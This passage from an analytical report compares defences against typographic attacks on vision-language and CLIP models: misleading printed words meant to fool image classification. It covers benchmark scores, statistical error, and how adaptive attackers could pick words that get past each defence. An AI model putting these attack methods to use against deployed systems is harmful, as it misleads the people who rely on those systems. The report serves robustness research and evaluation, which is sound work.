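This penalises a model for repeating the printed word, but it may also penalise correct answers. "Fire hydrant" could be among the five names closest to "traffic sign" even if the printed word had no effect on the model's answer. One defended model, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 99.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly under hard attacks and 97.9% under easy ones, but its open-ended scores were only 44.2 and 59.3, respectively. Much of that difference probably comes from the metric, so the multiple-choice results are easier to interpret.

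### What the models and defences scored

Waseda and colleagues tested six large vision-language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, Qwen, Llama and SmolVLM families. They tried three defences on each:

- **A prompt in two steps.** The model first describes the colours, shapes and other visual features of the image, then answers the question on the basis of its description. This method comes from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Its purpose is to make the model ignore text, although the wording that Waseda and colleagues reproduce never mentions text.
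- **Ignore-text training.** The model trains on 16,000 object questions about attacked images. This adapts the idea behind Defense-Prefix to models that answer in words.
- **Read-or-ignore training.** The model trains on 8,000 object questions and 8,000 reading questions, all about attacked images. This is the defence that Waseda and colleagues propose.

Both kinds of training use LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. For the 7B version of LLaVA, the read-or-ignore version took 2.5 hours on one graphics processor. The averages over the six models, in percent, are own calculations from the published scores:

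| Defence | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 65.1 | 68.4 | 62.4 |
| Two-step prompt | 93.1 | 70.3 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| Ignore-text training | 97.3 | 97.9 | 48.2 | 40.2 |
| Read-or-ignore training | 97.4 | 97.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 |

The two trained defences are practically tied on object questions, with ignore-text training slightly ahead under attack, so a benchmark with only the first two columns would rank ignore-text training first. But ignore-text training lowers reading accuracy on clean images by 20 points, while read-or-ignore training does not lower it on average.

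The loss differs greatly between models. These are the scores on clean reading questions:

| Model | No defence | Two-step prompt | Ignore-text training | Read-or-ignore training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 49.5 | 46.1 | 30.3 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 54.5 | 50.5 | 15.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 84.6 | 71.4 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 84.0 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 65.5 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 81.3 |
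| SmolVLM, 2B | 72.3 | 71.1 | 35.4 | 68.9 |

Ignore-text training may have taught the models to answer every question with an object rather than destroyed their ability to read. In an example from Waseda and colleagues, the 7B LLaVA answers "computer monitor" when it should read "iMac", although its attention still falls on the writing. That would differ from the loss caused by Dyslexify, which reduces the information about text in the image vector.

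Llama's improvement under read-or-ignore training also needs some caution, because the two-step prompt raised its reading score without any training. Its original score may have been low because of how it phrased its answers. Without Llama, average reading accuracy on clean images is 69.0% before the training and 68.8% after it (own calculation), which still supports the main claim that the defence does not noticeably harm reading.

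The prompt is a weak defence. It raised accuracy on attacked object questions for four models but lowered it for the other two, with Qwen3-VL falling from 72.4% to 64.0%. It also roughly doubles the time needed to answer.

### Whether the trained models decide when to read

Waseda and colleagues conclude that their training teaches models to use the question to determine whether to read or ignore text, but a simpler explanation also fits the scores.

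After ignore-text training, all six models were more accurate on attacked object questions than on clean ones, as were four of the six after read-or-ignore training. For Qwen2.5-VL with ignore-text training, accuracy was 98.4% on clean images, 98.5% under easy attacks, 98.7% under medium ones and 99.7% under hard ones. A model that ignored the added words completely would do equally well with and without them. The printed word is always one of the wrong options, so the models may have learned to rule out the option printed on the image. That would help most in the hard attacks, where the printed word is the most plausible wrong answer.

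The reading questions do not rule out a shortcut of this kind, because the added text is never the right answer to them either. All the added words are in DejaVu Sans, at 24 to 32 pixels and in one of eight colours. A model could do well in all four conditions by recognising this lettering and always ignoring it, whatever the question. Asking about the added text itself would test whether the model is really selective, because it would have to read the same word for one question and ignore it for another. Testing on photographs of handwritten notes, such as those in *SCAM*, would show whether the defence depends on the lettering.

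Some evidence on this comes from other datasets. Waseda and colleagues tested four of the models on Typo-D, a set of object questions with two options from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, and on four sets of questions about diagrams, charts, documents and infographics. The averages, in percent, are own calculations:

| Defence | Typo-D, clean | Typo-D, attacked | Diagrams and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
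| None | 90.1 | 60.8 | 50.1 |
| Two-step prompt | 91.7 | 74.2 | 38.6 |
| Ignore-text training | 78.0 | 74.7 | 45.8 |
| Read-or-ignore training | 90.9 | 87.3 | 54.4 |

Read-or-ignore training again does best on attacked images and preserves reading, so the models learned more than how to handle the RIO-Bench photographs. But they could also have learned to rule out the option written in the image, which would be enough to answer a Typo-D question correctly if the written word is the wrong one of the two options. Consistent with this, the 7B LLaVA was more accurate on the attacked Typo-D questions (91.7%) than on the clean ones (86.3%). The benefit was also uneven, as the 13B LLaVA reached only 62.5% under attack after the training, compared with 73.3% with the prompt.

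Typo-D also shows a loss of clean accuracy that RIO-Bench did not. Ignore-text training raised the 7B LLaVA's accuracy on clean RIO-Bench objects from 93.5% to 97.6% but lowered its accuracy on clean Typo-D questions from 94.9% to 45.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

Waseda and colleagues also tested which part of the model needs the training, by applying read-or-ignore training to the image encoder alone, the language model alone, and both. For Qwen2.5-VL, training only the language model raised accuracy on attacked object questions from 65.9% to 98.5%, the same as training both parts, while training only the image encoder lowered that accuracy to 62.3%. In the 7B LLaVA, training only the encoder helped with attacked object questions but lowered clean reading accuracy from 49.5% to 41.7%.

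This is expected from the structure of these models. The encoder processes the image without seeing the question, so it must either pass on or suppress information about the text for every question. The language model receives both the question and the image information, so it can use the text for one question and ignore it for another. Waseda and colleagues infer that defences which suppress text in the encoder are unsuitable for models that have to read.

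### Giving the encoder an instruction

An encoder could be selective if it received the question together with the image. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) describes LIVE, an encoder of this kind built at Google. LIVE starts from SigLIP, whose text encoder turns the instruction into a vector. A small added layer converts this vector into an extra input for the image encoder, alongside the image patches, so the same photograph gets a different image vector for each instruction.

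To train it, Mao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about ImageNet photographs, which produced about 16.4 million combinations of image, question and answer. The text encoder stays frozen. The image encoder learns to give an image and a question a vector close to the text vector of the right answer. For a batch of such combinations, the loss is the average over all pairs *i*, *j* of

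−log σ(yᵢⱼ × (t × zᵢ · aⱼ + b))

where zᵢ is the image vector under instruction *i*, aⱼ is the text vector of answer *j*, and yᵢⱼ is 1 if they belong together and −1 if they do not. As before, σ is the logistic function, and the model learns *t* and *b* during training. The loss is low if matching vectors are similar and all others are dissimilar.

One illustration uses a picture that contains both a fruit and misleading text. An instruction to attend to the type of fruit produces a vector that matches the fruit, and an instruction to attend to the text produces one that matches the text. RIO-Bench requires this behaviour, but one picture is not enough to measure accuracy under attack.

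Mao and colleagues also report results on MMVP, a benchmark of similar-looking image pairs that differ in one detail. In the category where that detail is text, accuracy rose from 26.7% for the ordinary SigLIP encoder to 66.7% for LIVE. Over all nine categories, it rose from 37.0% to 76.3%. Instructions evidently do not make the encoder worse at using text when text matters. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Mao and colleagues may have counted correct answers differently from the benchmark's creators, whose results they quote for comparison. The older encoders' category scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, but two of LIVE's are not.

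A practical drawback of LIVE is that it must process an image again for each new instruction. A company therefore cannot store one vector per image and reuse it for every search, as it can with CLIP. The encoder is only slightly larger, at 891 million parameters compared with 878 million.

### Removing heads from large vision-language models

Liu and colleagues tried the opposite approach and suppressed text in the encoders of large vision-language models regardless of the question. They used their random-direction method to find attention heads that respond to text, then tested seven models on RIO-Bench. The table gives accuracy on attacked object questions in percent, averaged over the easy, medium and hard attacks, with the published gains in percentage points:

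| Model | Undefended | Heads removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 62.95 | 63.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 70.11 | 71.69 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B-A3B | 64.98 | 66.11 | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 58.24 | 58.47 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3.5, 14B | 53.07 | 53.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 44.35 | 46.07 | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 48.24 | 49.78 | 1.53 |

These gains are far smaller than the 12 to 23 points the same method achieved for CLIP models on RTA-100. Waseda and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 96.1% for what appears to be the same 8B version of Qwen3-VL. If that figure applies here, removing the heads recovered only about 6% of the accuracy lost to the attack (own calculation).

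The difference in architecture may explain part of this. CLIP classifies an image by its class token, so stopping a few heads from copying text into that one vector is enough. Many large vision-language models have no class token and pass the vectors of all patches to the language model. Liu and colleagues therefore set the output of the selected heads to zero for every patch. They had chosen these heads by their effect on the top-left patch, assuming that it collects information about the whole image much as a class token does. If it does not, they may have picked the wrong heads. Hufe and colleagues expect a similar limit for Dyslexify, because it protects only the class token, while models such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors.

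On clean images, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points, but this does not establish that the models can still read as well as before. All the attacked results are for multiple-choice questions about objects, and Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the clean questions were about objects, text or both. If they were only about objects, the small change is no better evidence about reading than Dyslexify's small change on ImageNet-100. If they included reading, a small loss would not be surprising for an intervention that changes so little under attack. RIO-Bench already contains the questions needed to settle this, with and without misleading text.

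### Uses that do not need reading

Hufe and colleagues offer their "dyslexic" models as replacements where the risk of manipulation by text outweighs the benefit of reading it. One example is their classifier for skin lesions, which has no obvious use for text. A defence for that classifier would be acceptable even if it scored zero on the reading columns of RIO-Bench.

This does not hold for all medical images. Hufe and colleagues point out that X-rays often contain markers such as the letter "R" for the right side of the body. A model can detect a fracture without the marker but may need it to report which arm is broken.

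How much the loss matters depends on how many requests require reading. Let *r* be their share, and let the attack rate be the share of attacked images among the remaining requests, which ask about objects. If one model handles everything and all errors are equally bad, the defence raises overall accuracy above

break-even attack rate = (clean cost + r / (1 − r) × reading loss) / (clean cost + robustness gain)

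With r = 0, this is the ordinary break-even rate. The table applies it to two models with Dyslexify, using the small lexicon for the reading loss and ImageNet-100 for the other values (own calculation):

| Share of requests that need reading | Break-even attack rate, ViT-L | Break-even attack rate, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 7.9% |
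| 25% | 50.2% | 20.4% |

On object accuracy alone, Dyslexify looks slightly more worthwhile for ViT-L than for ViT-H. Once 1% of requests involve reading, it looks more worthwhile for ViT-H. If more than about 40% of requests involve reading, the defence lowers ViT-L's overall accuracy even when every object image contains a text attack. The exact percentages depend on whether recognising single words from a list resembles the reading that users need.

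An operator who knows in advance which requests need reading can avoid most of this loss by using the defence only for the others. The operator can easily leave out a prompt or skip blurring an image. With Defense-Prefix, the same stored image vectors work for reading if the descriptions omit the prefix. Even if a defence changes the model, the operator can run the undefended version alongside it. The reading requests then remain open to attack, but RIO-Bench suggests that attacks harm them less than object requests. Added text lowered the undefended models' average accuracy by 6 points on reading questions and by 29 on object questions.

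Separate models do not help when one request needs both abilities. A delivery robot looking for the blue van outside the pharmacy has to recognise the van whatever is written on it and read the pharmacy's sign.

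## How far the published differences can be trusted

Many of the differences between defences amount to a few photographs being classified differently. A different sample of images, another training run or a better choice of attack words could change results of this size.

### Sampling error

A model that classifies 70% of 1,000 photographs correctly would probably score slightly higher or lower on another 1,000 of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images, it is

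standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy is within two standard errors of what the model would score on an unlimited supply of similar images. All standard errors in this section were calculated for this report.

| Test set | Images | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Range of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT set | 110 | 70% | 4.4 | 61% to 79% |
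| Materzyńska set | 180 | 70% | 3.4 | 63% to 77% |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 70% | 1.4 | 67% to 73% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5,000 | 80% | 0.6 | 79% to 81% |

The formula assumes that the images are independent, which is doubtful for the Materzyńska set because it has only 20 objects. If a model got either all or none of the photographs of each object right, the set would be no more informative than 20 images, and the standard error would be about 10 points. The true standard error is probably between that and the formula's figure.

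To compare a model with its defended version, one can do better than subtract two uncertain accuracies, because both versions classify the same images. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. Only those that exactly one version gets right matter, and the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(images that exactly one version gets right) / n

If two classifiers are tested on the same 5,000 images and only one of them is right on 200 of those images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √200 / 5,000, or 0.28 percentage points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate samples would give 0.80 points, almost three times as much.

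This calculation needs the number of images that changed in each direction, and the papers on these defences generally give only the totals. Dyslexify cost ViT-H 17 photographs on ImageNet-100, but many different changes could add up to 17. Here are three invented cases:

| Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Standard error (points) | Loss divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
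| 25 | 8 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 42 | 25 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| 109 | 92 | 0.28 | 1.2 |

The defence almost certainly does some damage in the first case, but the loss in the last case could easily be chance. McNemar's test makes the same comparison by treating each image whose result changed as a coin toss. A fair coin tossed 67 times splits at least as unevenly as 42 to 25 about 5% of the time, so the middle case is borderline.

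### Which differences are larger than the noise

The gains under attack on the larger test sets are well beyond what chance would explain. Dyslexify's smallest gain on RTA-100 is 11.9 points, more than five standard errors even if one treats the two accuracies as coming from separate samples. On ImageNet-100 with printed words, its smallest gain is over 18 standard errors.

Differences on the small sets are less conclusive. ViT-g's gain of 9.4 points on the Materzyńska set amounts to 17 photographs, or about 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent. A paired comparison might well confirm the gain, but it requires the results for each photograph.

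Differences between good defences are often too small to rank them. On RTA-100, the random directions of Liu and colleagues beat the published Dyslexify result by 7.9 points for ViT-H, about four standard errors if the results are treated as unpaired. For ViT-L, Dyslexify is ahead by 2.1 points, or one standard error, and for ViT-B their results differ by four photographs. So there is good evidence that random directions work better on ViT-H, but not that either method is better on ViT-L or ViT-B.

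Most of the losses in clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 are uncertain. A net loss of *d* photographs exceeds two standard errors only if fewer than (*d* / 2)² photographs switched between correct and incorrect. ViT-g had a net loss of 33 with Dyslexify, so its limit is about 270. ViT-L had a net loss of 12, so its limit is 36, and a defence that changes the image vector could easily switch more photographs than that.

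The larger losses on other datasets are easier to establish. Defense-Prefix lowered accuracy on textures by 3.93 points. The percentages that Azuma and Matsui report are consistent with a test set of 1,880 images, so the loss would be 74 images, or 2.4 standard errors if the two accuracies are treated as independent. Dyslexify's loss of 1.74 points on aircraft with ViT-L appears to be 58 images out of 3,333. That loss would exceed two standard errors unless the defence changed whether the model was correct on more than 840 images, a quarter of the test set. The evidence that these defences can reduce accuracy on unusual kinds of images is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce it on ImageNet-100.

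### What random seeds measure

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with four random seeds, which set the random directions used to find the heads. For ViT-B/16, the standard deviation was 0.0 on all four attacked test sets, so the method gives the same result each time on the same photographs, probably because it selects the same heads. The 73.8% on the PAINT set is still an uncertain estimate of accuracy on new photographs, with a standard error of over 4 points.

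For some models, the seed adds a second source of uncertainty. ViT-bigG/14 averaged 75.0% on the PAINT set across seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The main results give 79.6% for this model, 4.6 points higher. The main results do not seem to be biased upward in general, because ViT-H/14 averaged slightly higher across seeds than in the main results. Over the five models, the two sets of PAINT results differ by only about half a point.

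The results of trained defences also depend on random choices made during training. Azuma and Matsui initialise the prefix randomly and pick one of 81 sentence templates at random at each training step. They report one result per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown, although the uneven results for different weights on the identity loss suggest that it is not negligible. A study needs several training runs to measure this variation, as well as the paired comparison to measure the sampling error.

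### Two reruns of Defense-Prefix

Two groups trained Defense-Prefix for what appears to be the same ViT-L model, and both used the same public copy of ImageNet-100. Their results, before and after the defence, are:

| Test set | Hufe and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.76% → 81.70% | 80.0% → 79.8% |
| RTA-100 | 54.4% → 62.2% | 54.6% → 62.9% |
| Materzyńska set | 50.6% → 82.8% | 51.7% → 77.2% |
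| PAINT set | 61.8% → 71.8% | 61.2% → 71.8% |

The results on RTA-100 and the PAINT set agree well. On clean images, the classifier with the prefix got 97 more photographs right in one test and about 10 fewer in the other. On the Materzyńska set, the scores with the prefix differ by about ten photographs. The images are essentially the same, so sampling error cannot explain this, and the two prefixes must be different.

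The training settings offer a possible reason:

| | Azuma and Matsui | Hufe and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L | ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14 |
| Passes over the training images | 10 | 6 | not stated |
| Images per update | 512 | 64 | not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.002 | not stated |

Six passes in batches of 64 give 4.8 times as many updates as ten passes in batches of 512 (own calculation). At the same learning rate, Hufe and colleagues' prefix could therefore move much further from its starting point. The defence loss rewards correct answers on ImageNet-100 classes, so longer training may have improved the prefix's accuracy on those classes as well as its resistance to text. Hufe and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which fits their prefix's 3.42-point drop on aircraft, but it remains a guess without the other group's settings.

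The two groups' results agree more closely for the undefended models. On RTA-100, the reported accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points for all five models. On clean ImageNet-100, they differ by up to 0.56 points, or 28 photographs, which is more than most of the drops in clean accuracy reported for Dyslexify. Details such as the wording of the class descriptions may explain the differences.

A rerun can also put a rival method at a disadvantage. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Defense-Prefix gained 32.2 points on the Materzyńska set with ViT-B/16 but only 1.7 with each of the two largest models. Settings that suit small models better than large ones could cause this. On RTA-100, though, the gain fell only from 9.3 points for the smallest model to 6.8 for the largest, so the steeper drop on the Materzyńska set may be due more to its eight words. Training the prefix for the largest models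 with several settings would show which explanation is right.

### How many photographs are in the test sets

An accuracy is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of images, so readers can use the published percentages to work out how many images a group used. Materzyńska and colleagues describe their set as 180 images of 20 objects, but one of their figure captions mentions 200. Their accuracies of 49.4% and 77.2% match 89 and 139 correct answers out of 180, but no whole number out of 200 gives either percentage, so 180 is almost certainly right.

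Azuma and Matsui report 171 images in 19 categories, and their percentages are consistent with a total of 171. Their version of the dataset probably lacks one object, since 180 images of 20 objects and 171 images of 19 objects both come to nine images per object.

The missing object does not fully explain why the results differ. Undefended ViT-B/32 classified 89 of the 180 images correctly in the original test and 74 of the 171 in the later one. Removing nine images can lower the number correct only to 80, so the model must have misclassified at least six images in the later test that it had classified correctly in the original, perhaps because the candidate labels or class descriptions differed. The projection's gain was 27.8 points in the original test and 34.5 in the later one, although both used the same defence and nearly the same photographs.

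Liu and colleagues list 171 images in this set and 110 in the PAINT set, but their percentages fit totals of 180 and 103. For example, they report an accuracy of 60.2% for undefended ViT-B/16 on the PAINT set. That is 62 out of 103, whereas the nearest possible scores out of 110 are 60.0% and 60.9%. The count of 103 is an inference from these percentages, and no published account confirms it. The code released by Liu and colleagues may show whether seven photographs are missing and why.

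The set is so small that the seven missing photographs could change the accuracy by several points. The defended ViT-B/16 classified 76 of 103 photographs correctly, or 73.8%. Its accuracy on the full set of 110 would be 69.1% if it misclassified all seven missing photographs and 75.5% if it classified them all correctly. Publishing a list of the image files with each model's answers would remove this doubt and also allow the paired comparison.

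### Settings chosen on images like the test images

Every defence has settings to choose, such as which heads to switch off, where to put a threshold or how much to mix old and new weights. Choosing the setting with the best test result makes the defence look better than it is, because the best result is partly luck.

Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 70% and someone tests them on the 110 photographs of the PAINT set. If any two settings differ in correctness on one photograph in ten, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average (own calculation), but it will average 70% on new photographs. If the designer picks the setting with the best average of clean and attacked accuracy, both its reported accuracies will tend to be too high.

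Results on new test images can be too favourable if those images resemble the ones used to configure the method. Dyslexify's search and one of its main tests both use ImageNet-100 images with printed words. Hufe and colleagues report that accuracy on the training images with printed words rose by more than 20 points for every model. On the corresponding test images, it rose by 19.9 points for ViT-B and 16.7 for ViT-bigG, so at least 3 points of ViT-bigG's gain apparently did not carry over to new images of the same kind.

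Their medical tests may be less independent than they look. The publications they cite for ISIC2019, the dataset they used to choose the heads, include those that introduced HAM10k and BCN20k, two of the three other test sets. If ISIC2019 contains photographs from those collections, the search may have used some of the test images. The results on HAM10k and BCN20k would then be weaker evidence that the defence works on new patients, even though the classes differ (ISIC2019 has only "benign" and "malignant" in this experiment).

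Liu and colleagues either choose the threshold for their heads on a calibration dataset or use the default of 1. They support the default with results on RTA-100, which is also one of their main test sets. This overlap probably does little harm, because thresholds of 0.5 and 1 gave nearly the same accuracy, but it would do more for a method whose results change sharply with its settings.

In a held-out choice, the designers fix every setting before they see any test results. They could rank the heads on ImageNet-100 with printed words, choose the threshold on the PAINT set, and then test once on RTA-100. For clean accuracy, they could choose the settings on ImageNet-100 and test on aircraft, textures and food. The words should differ between selection and testing, as well as the pictures. Materzyńska and colleagues, for example, split their list of English words into 182,329 for training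 and 20,258 for validation, so their projection could not do well by learning particular words.

The mixing coefficient of PAINT raises the same issue. Ilharco and colleagues tested the fine-tuning on new objects and words, but the coefficient also needs to be chosen using images outside the final test, because some point on a trade-off curve will always happen to suit a particular set of 110 photographs.

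### Words chosen to fool the model

Most of the test sets use wrong words chosen at random or without regard to the model. This is reasonable for estimating the harm from stray text, but an attacker can choose the word. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) uses a large vision-language model to suggest a class that resembles the pictured one. For a picture of a Volkswagen, "Audi" is a better attack word than "McLaren" because the cars look more alike. Such words lowered accuracy more than random ones did, and adding a plausible description further strengthened the attack on average.

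Wang and colleagues used CLIP itself to choose the words for their similarity-based attacks, which succeeded more often than random words. They used each word only once in a set of 579 images, and the success rate rose further when they allowed more repetition. They also found that attacks succeed less often on images that the model classifies confidently without text, so a test set of clear, easy photographs will make a model look more robust.

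Two defences that are equally accurate against random words can differ greatly against words chosen by an attacker. In a hypothetical example, defence A fails against every word on 20% of the photographs and none on the rest, while defence B fails against 20% of the words on every photograph. With one random word per photograph, both score 80%. If an attacker can try all the words on each photograph, A still scores 80% but B scores zero.

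A fair test of this kind runs the search against the defended model. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, even though their designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that evaluators must tune them carefully to each defence.

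By this standard, testing a defence on the same fixed images as the undefended model is not enough. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive evaluation is standard practice but consider it infeasible for Dyslexify, because text attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker cannot use gradients to improve a word in small steps. But an attacker does not need gradients to try words one by one or to use the similarity method of Wang and colleagues.

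Printing each of the 99 wrong class names in turn on all 5,000 test images of ImageNet-100 would require 495,000 classifications. To build its defence for ViT-B, Dyslexify tried at least eight heads, each on about 100,000 ordinary images and as many attacked ones, which required at least 1.6 million classifications (own calculation). Testing every wrong class name would therefore take less than a third of that computation. With the position and lettering fixed, it would also find the most damaging word on the list for each image, whereas a gradient search can miss the strongest attack.

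Tuning the attack to the defence means looking for what each one leaves open:

- **Dyslexify and random directions** leave many heads on, and some text may still reach the image vector through them.
- **Defense-Prefix** changes only the class descriptions. An attacker can try words associated with a class instead of its name, as "meow" worked for "Siamese cat" against the original CLIP.
- **Suppression only when a head is unusually active** depends on a threshold. Small or faint lettering might influence the answer without reaching it.
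- **Blurring** fails on any lettering that CLIP can read and the detector misses.

Nobody appears to have published such tests for these defences, so it is unknown how much of their robustness would survive. Words chosen for such a test would probably lower the undefended model's accuracy too, so the robustness gain could shrink or grow. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by 1 point and its robustness gain falls from 20 points to 5, the break-even rate rises from 4.8% to 16.7%.
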